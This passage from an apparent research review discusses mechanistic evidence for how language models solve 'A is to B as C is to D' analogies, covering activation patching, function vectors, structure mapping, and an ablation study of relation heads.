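A model that first extracted "author of" from *Persuasion* and Jane Austen and then applied it to *1984* would be chaining two steps linked by the relation. The written solutions to Russin and colleagues' grid analogies chain steps in the same way. Experiments with function vectors show that models can carry out the second step when given the relation as a vector.

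But computing in stages can't be enough to count as chaining, because then everything a Transformer with more than one layer does would count. A stricter test is whether an intermediate state represents the relation, so that replacing it with the state for another relation changes the answer to match. For example, researchers could patch B's state from "Don Quixote is to Spanish as" into the question about 1984. The answer should change from Orwell to English if the state represents the relation, whereas "Spanish" would mean the model had only copied a word. Lee and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because its patches moved everything in B's state at once and kept the relation the same.

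For word patterns, the last two stages resemble lookups, but the first compares words in the prompt and assigns them roles. The model can't retrieve from memory that the third word repeats the first. The first stage is closer to what Gentner means by analogy, because it ignores what the words are and keeps only how they relate.

The small models of Minegishi and colleagues don't need to extract a relation from an example when they answer, because the token f already stands for the mapping and training has already matched the domains. The experiments on function vectors and word patterns, by contrast, involve one simple relation at a time and never require a model to match two whole systems of relations. The story questions do require such matching, but the evidence there is only correlational. The interventions therefore support "extract, then apply" for simple analogies but neither confirm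 nor refute the small-model account.

Xu and colleagues suggest another way to describe these questions, treating "A is to B as C is to D" as a special case of transfer between similar items, where each item is an ordered pair. The pair *Persuasion* and Jane Austen would then resemble the pair *1984* and George Orwell. This description fits judging a finished analogy better than completing one, because a model that has to produce "Orwell" doesn't yet have the second pair.

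An explanation of how a model answers directly may not apply when it writes out its reasoning. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tested Gemma-4-26B, which processes images as well as text. Switching off the three attention heads most important for relations reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. With those heads still off, the model got 100 percent right when it could write out its reasoning first.
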